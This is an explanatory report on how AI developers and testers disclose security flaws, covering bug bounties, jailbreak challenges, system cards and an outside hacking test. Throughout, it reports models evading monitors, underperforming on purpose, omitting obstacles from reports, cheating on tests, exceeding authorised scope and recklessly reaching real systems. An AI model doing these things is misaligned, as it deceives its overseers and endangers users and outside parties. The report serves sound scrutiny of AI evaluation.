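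Severity scales don't fit these failures very well either. NCC's highest impact rating is for flaws that let an attacker read or change all the data in a system, or run their own code on it. NCC judged that the worst result of prompt injection in WhatsApp would usually be an incorrect summary, and did not consider this a serious security risk. That is sensible for a tool that summarises group chats, but a bank's chatbot that gave customers false information about a loan could cost them a lot of money even if no intruder read any data. The scale also has no obvious place for an attack that works one time in 20, which may be enough for an attacker who can send it to thousands of people.

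### Would fuller reports help attackers?

The main argument for short letters is that a full report can help an attacker. The WhatsApp reports are a good test of this argument because they run to 118 and 76 pages and describe flaws that Meta had not fixed. Meta itself asked Trail of Bits to publish. In NCC's report, some file paths have been removed from the code listings, but the surrounding code remains, and the published pages still carry the footer "Client Confidential".

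The timing of publication removed much of the danger of disclosure. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) appeared on 27 August, four months after the firm's retests, and none of the findings left entirely unfixed in either report was rated above low. Some risk remains because an attacker can learn from the Trail of Bits report that Meta was still using the older encryption library.

Meta's example may not apply to other companies. Meta had an unusually strong reason to publish because it wanted to persuade users that even its own engineers couldn't read their messages, and it had designed the system to withstand people who knew it well. Companies are also more likely to publish reports that don't damage them, so the public ones probably understate the problems testers usually find.

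Security risk is a good reason to leave out network maps and working attacks, but a much weaker reason to leave out the hours worked, the access given, the exclusions or the name of whoever checked the fixes, because none of these shows an attacker how to get in. A count of serious unfixed flaws might encourage an attack, but the company can publish the count after fixing them.

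## Bug bounty disclosures by AI companies

Bug bounty hunters have nearly the opposite incentive from the auditors in Gujarat, because they earn money only when they find a problem. But the company writes the rules, judges the reports and usually decides what the public learns, so the public record of a bounty program can be as incomplete as an attestation letter.

### How a bounty runs

The company first publishes rules that list the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for, the rewards and the conditions for legal protection. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it, usually through a platform such as Bugcrowd (which OpenAI uses) or HackerOne (which Anthropic uses). In a step called triage, staff try to reproduce the flaw, check whether they already knew about it and decide how serious it is. If the report qualifies, the company pays the researcher, fixes the flaw and decides when the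 details can be published. The researcher controls only where to look and whether to report a flaw, as one did after finding METR's exposed database.

Outsiders normally can't see reports that fail triage, whether they were nonsense or described a real problem outside the rules. The company may also judge whether the researcher acted in good faith, a decision over which Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion".

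Accepted reports are sometimes visible to the public. When OpenAI's bounty opened, its public page showed accepted reports and payments. Fortune (2023) reported that most payments were between $200 and $300, with one of $6,500. A reader could infer from these amounts that most of the flaws were minor, but could not tell what they were.

OpenAI's original rules required researchers to keep their findings confidential until its security team authorised disclosure, typically within 90 days, according to BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*. SQ Magazine gives the same 90-day window for Google's AI bounty. OpenAI also promises a public list of confirmed flaws that have a CVE number, an identifier in the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Each entry links to an advisory, and OpenAI will credit the finder on request. Companies have often not requested CVE numbers for flaws in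 online services, which they can fix without any action by customers, so a short list is weak evidence that few flaws existed.

### Which flaws qualify

A traditional bounty pays for flaws in code, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person. The three companies differ on whether they also pay for prompt injections, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, and jailbreaks, in which a user persuades a model to answer a request it should refuse.

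| Programme | Flaws in code and infrastructure | Hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public bounties | Yes | Yes, if the attack works at least half the time | No |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | No | No | Yes, for dangerous biology |
| Anthropic's public bounty | Yes | Unclear, but "model content and responses" don't qualify | No |
| Anthropic's classifier bounty | No | No | Yes |
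| Google's AI bounty | Yes | No | No |

OpenAI added a public bounty for safety in March 2026, bringing its total to two. The new programme pays when an attacker's text reliably tricks a victim's AI agent into doing something harmful or leaking private data (OpenAI, 2026). The programme excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI runs private campaigns on particular harms. Anthropic asks people to email jailbreaks to a separate address. According to its page on voluntary commitments, Anthropic also runs a bounty for its classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and answers.

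Google launched its AI bug bounty in October 2025 (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope, though Google still wants to hear about them. SecurityWeek calls these "content-related issues", so an injection that made a Google product leak someone's email might still qualify under another category.

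A hidden instruction that works one time in 20 can be enough for an attacker, but it falls short of the 50% threshold in OpenAI's safety bounty. The bounty covers OpenAI's own products, so a bank that builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model shouldn't assume that bounty hunters have tried to hijack that chatbot.

### Anthropic's public challenge

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get past the classifiers guarding its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. A single method that worked on all eight counted as a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part, holding more than 300,000 chats over roughly 3,700 combined hours.

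Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case of one. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

An outsider can calculate from these numbers that participants worked about 925 hours for each person who cleared all the questions, and 3,700 hours for the one universal jailbreak. The prize money comes to about $15 an hour, so a criminal group with more at stake might try harder.

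One success is too few to estimate the rate precisely. If successes arrived at random at a constant rate, the 95% interval for one success in 3,700 hours would run from one per 660 hours to one per 146,000. The rate probably wasn't constant either, since all four successes came at the end and a summary read on the fifth day would have shown no successes.

Anthropic had earlier run a private round with a prototype of the classifiers, in which 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months and found no universal jailbreak. The later round's figure of one in 3,700 hours doesn't establish that the later system was weaker. If the true rate were one per 3,700 hours, 3,000 hours of work would produce none about 44% of the time. The rounds also differed in that the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical, and the first group had ten questions to get through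 rather than eight.

Anthropic points out that it made the public challenge easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants got immediate feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic didn't patch the classifiers all week. It also admitted that the grader had made mistakes, and estimated that rerunning it would have changed the result of 0.26% of submissions.

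The published chart shows 339 people passing the first question, which is also the number of participants. The total therefore seems to leave out anyone who failed that question, so the share of people who passed every question may be lower than the 1.2% the figures imply. The chart also shows that hundreds of people got past the classifiers at least once. This is less reassuring than Anthropic's headline result, which is about a method that works on every question, because an attacker may need only one answer.

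### OpenAI's private biology bounty

OpenAI's biology bounty has a similar aim but is much more secretive. The latest edition, from July 2026, turned a series of temporary contests into a permanent private programme (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers apply with their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. A universal jailbreak now earns $50,000, twice the previous amount. The programme started with GPT-5.6, and OpenAI tells participants about later changes in scope.

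OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* states that the nondisclosure agreement for the April edition covers all prompts, completions (the model's answers), findings and communications. A participant who finds a method that also works on a rival's model apparently can't warn the rival without OpenAI's permission.

The July announcement omits the number of participants, hours and successes, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate or even an upper bound on it. The only useful figure is the reward, which is hard to interpret. OpenAI may have doubled it because researchers kept failing and needed a reason to continue, or because they had succeeded and OpenAI wanted to learn what else they could find.

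The contest's editions would be hard to compare even with the results. In 2025, OpenAI asked for one prompt that would get its model to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry, while the April 2026 edition had five questions about biology. If the questions are about equally hard, five should be easier than ten.

OpenAI has a good reason to keep the prompts and answers secret, because they might help someone make a weapon. It could still publish the number of participants, hours and successes, as Anthropic did for chemical weapons. The participants' silence is uninformative, because the agreement binds both those who succeeded and those who failed. OpenAI's own silence is slightly more informative, because a company with no successful attacks to report would usually say so. Anthropic has also become more private since its challenge. In May 2025 it moved participants from an earlier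 bounty to a new invitation-only one for the classifiers on Claude Opus 4.

### Why a count of reports is ambiguous

OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 209 submissions by March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. A year later the total was 409, according to the news aggregator Particle News. The pace rose from about nine a month to about 17, which doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's products had become less secure.

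The number of flaws the public hears about is the number that exist, times the share that searchers find, times the share of those that the company discloses. Suppose the company discloses half of the flaws that searchers find. The public hears of five flaws if the product has 100 and searchers find 10% of them, or if it has ten and searchers find them all.

The share of flaws that searchers find depends on how hard they look, which depends partly on the reward. In March 2025, just as the pace began to rise, OpenAI increased its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000. It has since raised rewards again. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. The count will probably rise faster as a result, even if the products' security doesn't change. OpenAI's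 engineers also use its models to find flaws, which tends to lower the count because a flaw fixed internally never earns a bounty.

A bank comparing two suppliers shouldn't prefer one just because it has fewer bug reports, since that supplier may simply pay smaller bounties. The bank can judge better by how serious the flaws were and how quickly each supplier fixed them.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

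The estimate of 84 flaws in WhatsApp's AI came from a method called capture-recapture, which biologists use to count fish in a lake.

Suppose one group finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with five in common. The second group found five of the first group's 20, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws, the total is about 60 (20 × 15 ÷ 5). The two groups together found 30 different flaws, so about 30 would remain undiscovered.

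The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. It would be 100 with three flaws in common and about 38 with eight. It also assumes that the groups work independently, that the product doesn't change between the searches, and that someone can tell when two reports describe the same flaw. Most importantly, it assumes every flaw is equally easy to find.

Easy flaws break that last assumption, because everyone finds them. If the five shared flaws were so obvious that any competent tester would have spotted them, then the groups found 15 and 10 harder flaws with none in common, which suggests that there are many more. Even with 150 hard flaws in total, two groups finding 15 and 10 of them at random would have no overlap about a third of the time, so the true total could easily be 155 instead of 60.

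Different people often report the same flaw to bounty programs, and the share of duplicates helps show how many flaws remain undiscovered, but companies rarely publish it. Bounty programs also discourage duplicates. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, for example, exclude issues that Google already knows about. A company could still publish how many valid reports were duplicates. If 190 of the last 200 repeated a known flaw, few flaws of the kinds researchers know how to find probably remain, whereas if only ten did, there are probably many left. Keeping the findings themselves secret makes this count more informative, because researchers who can't see each other's findings are more likely to work independently.

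### What AI tools changed in 2026

AI tools have made it much easier to search for security flaws. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, to a group of approved customers. It found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that the browser's developer, Mozilla, rated as high severity, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). It also showed that 30 known flaws were worse than people had thought. Zorz's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes a five-stage plan that OpenAI had already published for handling the expected rise in such discoveries. Under the plan, a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

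The same tools let people with little skill submit convincing but worthless reports. In March, Google warned about a surge of AI-written reports, some describing flaws that didn't exist (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of product flaws under its open-source bounty until 2027. It explained that "the vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google's AI bounty is a separate programme.

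Other changes were less drastic. In the spring, Google shifted its Android and Chrome rewards towards quality and real-world impact, as ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) describes. GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty into a public and a private programme in July, according to Hale's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026). OpenAI now pays extra for high-quality reports, Pogorelec notes.

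The number of reports a company receives is now a very poor measure of its security. A period with few reports can also be misleading. Google's open-source bounty, for example, will record few new product flaws in late 2026 regardless of how secure the software is. Old clean records are less reliable too, because current tools, which attackers can also use, may find flaws that people missed when they searched a product by hand in 2024. Capture-recapture estimates of the number of flaws will be too low if both groups rely on the same AI model, since they will tend to find the same flaws.

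### A proposal for standard reports and legal protection

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and co-authors, 2025) proposes a common system for reporting AI flaws. Two of the co-authors, Cohen and Sherrets, also describe it in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. Researchers would file standardised reports under clear rules of engagement, and developers would promise legal protection for research in good faith (a "safe harbour"). A central hub would collect and analyse reports from across the industry, because a flaw in one company's model may also affect others. HackerOne sells bounty services, so it would probably benefit if developers adopted the system.

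The proposal grew out of an October 2024 workshop, summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, had worked as a penetration tester, where rules determine whom to tell about a flaw and when. He found no such rules for AI. If a flaw lies in a model that many companies build on, it isn't clear whether the researcher should tell the developer, the companies or all of them. A bank, for example, might never hear about a flaw in the model behind its chatbot.

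Researchers also lack clear legal protection. Cohen and Sherrets point out that terms of service often ban "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and a broad reading of either could cover ordinary research. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council told the workshop that the law needs to explicitly protect research into problems such as bias and harmful outputs, as it does security research on software. He added that examples of researchers being deterred would help make the case, which suggests that advocates didn't yet have many.

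The companies' own bounty rules contain the main arguments against treating AI flaws like software flaws. According to BestHub's summary, OpenAI's original rules excluded model safety problems because they are not discrete bugs that someone can fix. SecurityWeek reports that Google similarly didn't think a reward programme was the right way to handle jailbreaks. These objections have some merit, since a developer may have to retrain a model to stop one kind of bad answer, and retraining may only make that answer rarer.

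That is a reasonable argument against paying for every jailbreak, but a weaker one against recording them. A standard report could state which version of the model failed, how many attempts were made, and how many succeeded. OpenAI's 50% rule for hijacked agents already requires this kind of evidence, so the company evidently thinks it can judge flaws that appear only some of the time.

The danger of publishing a working jailbreak is a stronger objection, and a hub that stored every developer's unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for hackers. It could reduce the risk by telling the affected developers first and publishing only the type of flaw, the products and the dates. Too many worthless reports may be the hardest problem in practice. If Google couldn't keep up with submissions to one of its bounties, a hub for the whole industry would need a large staff and someone to pay for it.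 A standard form might not help much, because AI tools can easily fill it in.

A hub that managed to sort the reports could identify flaws that several researchers had found independently, which no outsider can do now. It could publish these overlaps for each product without describing any attacks.

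## System cards and what independent testers add

Until such a hub exists, a bank that wants to know how the model behind its chatbot behaves will mostly rely on the developer's system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, shows how much a card can contain. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its own test of GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, so readers can compare one of the card's main claims with an outsider's evidence.

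### What the card contains

The card opens with the seven points that OpenAI considers most important. Five describe improvements or new protections. One of the others concerns a dangerous level of hacking ability, and in the last OpenAI concedes that the model has become harder to monitor.

The chapters that follow run to well over 70 pages. About four cover resistance to jailbreaks and hidden instructions, which would probably interest the bank most. About 50 cover whether the model behaves as intended and whether OpenAI's staff could tell if it didn't. Outside testers' results take up about three of those 50.

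System cards devote very little space to the security of the company's own computers. OpenAI describes encrypting saved copies of the model, restricting access to them, and running monitors that alert staff who can stop a task. A bank worried about its customers' data would need to consult the SOC 2 report instead.

The last main chapter applies OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for rating dangerous abilities. A model gets the top rating, Critical, in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI had warned before the release that it could not rule out this level, and in the card it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical.

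OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's commentary on the card, summarises its main points, several of them unflattering. The new models resisted jailbreaks less well at first, so OpenAI adjusted what they refuse. They were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

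### Who tested what, and under which conditions

The table covers the main security claims about GPT-6 Astra, from the card and from related announcements.

| Claim | Who ran the test | Safeguards | Attempts | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It refuses known jailbreaks | OpenAI | Off | A fixed set of prompts | Share refused, with margins of error |
| It withstands attackers who adapt | OpenAI | Off | Varies; one success defeats the model | A success rate for each number of attempts |
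| It ignores hidden instructions | OpenAI, partly with the testing company Gray Swan | Not given beside the result | Not given beside the result | 99.79% resisted in OpenAI's own test |
| It treats under-18s appropriately | OpenAI | On, for that age group | Hard cases based on real use | A score for each subject |
| It stays within its authorised scope | OpenAI | Off for the older model, unclear for Astra | Not given beside the result | 0% violations |
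| It misbehaves less in coding work | OpenAI | Not given in the overview | More than 54,000 tasks | In the overview, only a ratio |
| It has Critical hacking ability | OpenAI; the testing firm Irregular ran related tests | Not given beside Irregular's result | 226 challenges in Irregular's main test | OpenAI's verdict; Irregular's count |

Nearly every test is OpenAI's own, and OpenAI also chose the comparisons. The results may still be accurate. OpenAI cautions that figures for older models may come from versions later than the original releases, and that readers generally shouldn't compare scores across cards. It has also retired two tests of hidden instructions because recent models score near the maximum. These reasons are sensible, but they mean the bank can't work out its own trend from one card to the next.

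Turning the safeguards off makes a jailbreak test stricter. OpenAI normally adds other protections, such as classifiers, so the bank's chatbot should resist jailbreaks better than the table suggests if it gets the same protections. The bank still can't calculate how much better, because a jailbreak that works on the model may also work on the classifier.

The comparison with older models is less informative than it looks, because OpenAI told automated attackers to find prompts that would jailbreak its past models, then gave those prompts to both the old models and Astra. The old models were bound to do badly, as OpenAI acknowledges. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. This tests whether the protection extends to new attacks, though OpenAI built both attackers.

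Before the release, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for hacking, so about one in 12 got through. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working against Astra, someone who tried 20 of them would have an 83% chance of at least one success. The card's second jailbreak test accounts for repeated attempts by counting the model as defeated if any of them succeeds. Such results are much more useful to a bank because attackers rarely stop after one try.

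Resistance to hidden instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If strangers sent the bank's chatbot 100,000 documents containing such instructions, and the rates held, 210 attacks would still succeed, down from 3,770. The rates may well not hold, because OpenAI's automated attacker produced the test attacks, and OpenAI had used the same approach to train the model to resist them. A fraudster who tries a new kind of attack might succeed more often.

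Another part of the card affects how to interpret the claim about coding work. In a simulation of internal tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. If a monitor that reads this reasoning caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if the two models misbehaved equally often. OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors, so evasion probably doesn't explain the whole drop, though it could explain some of it. The overview presents the two findings two points apart without connecting them.

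### From the card to the launch announcement

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement for customers, describes a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it is allowed to do. The break-in at Hugging Face inspired the test. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases "without production safeguards", and Astra in 0%. The wording leaves unclear whether Astra also ran without safeguards.

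The claim also doesn't include the number of attempts, so a reader can't put an upper bound on the true rate. OpenAI designed the test after a failure it knew about. If it also trained Astra to avoid that kind of failure, a score of zero shows that the training worked on the known problem but is weaker evidence about problems not yet found.

OpenAI seems to have recognised that people could read too much into such results. Six days after the release, it revised the card to explain how this test related to the model's training. It added that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The card's opening point on alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends) now also mentions the limits that arise when a model can tell it is being tested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a separate, shorter web page with the same seven points,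 omits that sentence, so someone who reads only that page sees the reassuring point on alignment without this caveat.

### The UK institute's test

The UK institute tested only hacking ability. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with help from a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed it. The institute had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in an earlier test, but it did not do so in Zero Energy, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

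In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, while an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5% of the time. The high rate is therefore well established for Zero Energy, but the institute tested only that network, so the rate may not hold for others.

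*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The cost fell by about 60% between two models released less than 11 weeks apart. Some headlines used a more dramatic number, such as the five hours in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), which was roughly the time of the fastest run and about a third of the median.

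The institute was open about the conditions that limit its result.

| Condition of the test | How it changes the conclusion |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off | The result does not show what an ordinary customer can do with the public model. It matters more for anyone who gets round the safeguards. |
| Automated protection but no security team | A team that was watching might have stopped the attack. The test can't show whether the models would have escaped notice. |
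| A setup error gave extra starting access | The models proved what they could do from a position like that of an intruder with a foothold, but not that they could get in from outside. |
| One Windows protection was off, and software updates dated from before September 2026 | Success might be rarer on a fully protected, up-to-date network. |
| A small network with no cloud services or real users | The effect could go either way, since there were fewer ways in but also less to search. |
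| One narrow goal | The models gained control of the target systems. Staying hidden or causing damage would be further steps. |
| A limited budget and no human helper | The models might do better with more money or a skilled partner, so the result may understate the danger. |

Most of these conditions make the result less alarming, but the last makes it more alarming. The institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", which is right for the models' ability on this network. The findings are not a minimum for what attackers can do to real companies, because most of the other conditions made the attack easier than it might be elsewhere.

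The importance of each caveat also depends on the reader. The test's lack of defenders gives some reassurance to the bank, whose security team watches its network around the clock, but almost none to a small supplier with nobody on duty at night. An insurer that covers both should care a good deal about which clients resemble Zero Energy. The setup error matters less to a company that already assumes some intruder will eventually get a password. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately next time, which should show how hard the first step is.

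The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in its abstract that safeguards were off during testing, which is the most important caveat for a summary to keep. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told The Guardian the institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and that the public version had tighter protections. Approved security professionals can get a version that refuses less but is still monitored, so the test is a closer guide for them than for the public.

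### What the institute confirmed, and what it left open

OpenAI makes two claims about hacking in its system cards. The first is that its models are dangerous without safeguards, and the second is that its safeguards make them safe enough to release. The institute concluded that its test results support the first claim and OpenAI's Critical rating, because the models devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Because the safeguards were off, the test could not provide evidence about the second claim, which is the one a bank or regulator most needs to check.

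OpenAI should get only limited credit for the agreement. A Critical rating sounds like an admission, which people usually believe more readily than a boast, but it is also good advertising to customers who want a model that can find their security flaws. OpenAI therefore had less reason to hide the model's hacking ability than to exaggerate the strength of its safeguards.

A model can't pretend to break into a network, so the institute's twelve successes prove an ability, which makes them stronger in this respect than almost everything in the alignment chapter. A low score on a hacking test, or a perfect score for good behaviour, might only reflect deliberate behaviour during the test. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on purpose without its monitors noticing, at least when told to. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are also weaker evidence because, as the institute says, it might have succeeded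 with more time or different prompting.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a second outside measurement, made in cooperation with OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the firm's main test, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. From these counts, readers can calculate that the success rates were 38% and 15% and that a gap this large is very unlikely to be luck. They could not have done so from a bare statement that Astra had "significantly improved."

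The institute's report was less useful to buyers because it appeared two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release and almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's. It also covered only OpenAI's models, so a bank can't use it to rank suppliers. The institute expects to test other companies' models on the same network.

### How often developers support their claims

A study presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives a rough idea of how well model documentation in general supports its claims. It examined 412 claims and judged 38.1% of them well supported, but only 26.3% of the safety claims. This fits the earlier finding by Mamirov and colleagues that documentation has its largest gaps in safety-critical subjects.

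The bank shouldn't apply the 26.3% directly to OpenAI. The ICML study mostly covers model cards on Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model with a page or two of description, and the GPT-6 Astra card isn't comparable to those. A poorly supported claim may also still be true. The bank can best use the study's figures as a starting point for a supplier it knows nothing about, expecting a typical safety claim to lack good evidence until it sees the details.

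Even a precise score can mislead if nobody checks how the model got it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes research by the security company Dreadnode in which 22 leading models attempted 23 hacking exercises. The researchers audited 1,518 records individually. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions. The models passed 41.5% of exercises on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. Explicitly banning cheating and threatening consequences reduced it but did not end it.

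Earlier audits had found much less cheating. One by NIST found it in 0.3% of the records for Cybench, a well-known set of hacking exercises. The difference may come partly from the models and partly from how hard each team looked. Kouremetis notes that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported pass rates near 100% on Cybench without an audit for cheating. A reader of that card would probably have overestimated the model's skill and learned nothing about its tendency to cheat. That tendency could matter more to the bank than the model's skill, because a chatbot that takes shortcuts in a test may also take them with customers' accounts.

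Zero Energy is less exposed to this problem. The network was new, so nobody had published a solution, and the institute kept internet access off.

### Models that never get a card

A model that a company decides not to release because of poor test results gets no system card, and the public may hear nothing about it. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

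OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 26 October, covers a smaller related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and includes many of the same alignment tests. Outsiders can therefore look up how Terra did in a test of staying within its scope, but for the model that failed, they have mainly a few sentences in the press.

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is mildly good news about OpenAI, since it shows a bad result can stop a release. But it also means published cards are a selected sample, like the one clean letter from a company that tried three assessors. The comparison is imperfect because a developer may have repaired the model between attempts, though it may also have adjusted the model until it passed those particular tests.

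According to its system card, GPT-6.2 Astra tends to leave obstacles out of its reports. A bank might consider this a minor fault unless it knew that GPT-6.1 Astra, a shelved model in the same line, had reportedly been deceptive. That history justifies a closer look, though the two problems may be unrelated. A short public notice listing the tests GPT-6.1 Astra failed and the broad reason it was shelved would have let readers make the connection without relying on a newspaper's sources.

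### What happens after publication

Developers can revise a card after publishing it, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a log of six changes made during September. Nineteen days after the release, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the original tests wrongly. It also removed a chart comparing how often models reason about being graded or monitored, "to reduce confusion". The log is good practice, because later readers at least know that the chart existed. A copy of the card saved on the first day has the wrong health scores and no warning about them.

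Revisions depend on the developer noticing a problem and deciding to include it in the card. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had accessed real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

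A bank that downloaded the card when it chose its model would not learn from that copy about an incident Anthropic disclosed later. It would have to follow the company's announcements and work out which models they concerned. A partial remedy could be to mention past incidents in the cards for new models. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI refers to the Hugging Face break-in and describes the stricter controls it introduced afterwards. This helps people choosing the new model, but those still using an old one would need a dated notice on that model's card.

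The incidents also show that any test description can be wrong, because a card normally describes the test its writers meant to run. Both Anthropic and the UK institute ran tests on networks that were not set up as intended. The institute's mistake gave the models a head start inside a closed simulation, while Anthropic's let them reach other people's computers. Only the test records will show whether a test ran as described, so it is worth asking whether anyone checked them.

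### The developers' defence

Developers can fairly answer that their cards disclose more than any law once required. No rule made OpenAI warn the public before release that Astra might reach the Critical level, and the company could have described GPT-6.2 Astra without dwelling on its weaker resistance to jailbreaks. Developers can also publish such material outside their cards, as Anthropic, for instance, does in separate risk reports. If buyers choose the supplier whose card contains the fewest admissions, developers will learn to admit less. A card that doesn't mention monitoring should therefore worry the bank more than OpenAI's statement that monitoring has become harder.

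The other part of the defence is that detail can help attackers. This is partly true even of success rates, because an attacker who sees a figure of 8.5% learns that repeated attempts may work. But a determined attacker can discover that by trying, whereas a bank can't lawfully or cheaply repeat OpenAI's tests.

The argument also doesn't justify the blanks in the table of OpenAI's claims, such as the missing number of attempts behind the 0% result. The UK institute published the equivalent facts about its own test, including its mistake in setting up the test.

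## What reviewers with access to the full text reported

Outsiders can see that OpenAI left out the number of attempts behind GPT-6 Astra's 0% result, but only someone who has read the private record can tell whether that number would change a reader's view of the result. Anthropic has let METR read unredacted versions of some of its risk reports, along with other internal material, and METR has published its opinion of the reports and the redactions.

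The first two reports were about sabotage, which Anthropic defines as a model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might hide a back door in code to help future misaligned models. The bank has more ordinary worries about its chatbot, but it also relies on documents that a supplier has edited.

### Four tests for a redaction

In October 2025, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that the sabotage risk from two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, was very low. Anthropic asked METR to judge the report's redactions by four tests, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR applied the same tests to a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic has since included the tests in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026),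 a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks.

| Test | What the reviewer judges | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of material the company removed, and how much | Fairly small cuts, about training methods, data filtering, differences between models and internal research | Five passages |
| Justification | Whether the company's public reasons are right | Yes | Broadly yes, with two imprecise labels |
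| Balance | Whether the cuts weigh the company's legitimate interests reasonably against the public's interest in transparency | Yes | Yes, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage |
| Materiality | Whether any cut bears on the reviewer's disagreements with the report | Two kinds of detail mattered to METR's assessment | No large influence on METR's conclusions |

The materiality test concerns only the reviewer's disagreements with the company. It therefore doesn't cover redacted evidence that led the reviewer to agree, even though a public reader who hasn't seen that evidence may be unable to reach the same conclusion. METR avoided this problem in October by reporting which redactions mattered to its assessment as a whole.

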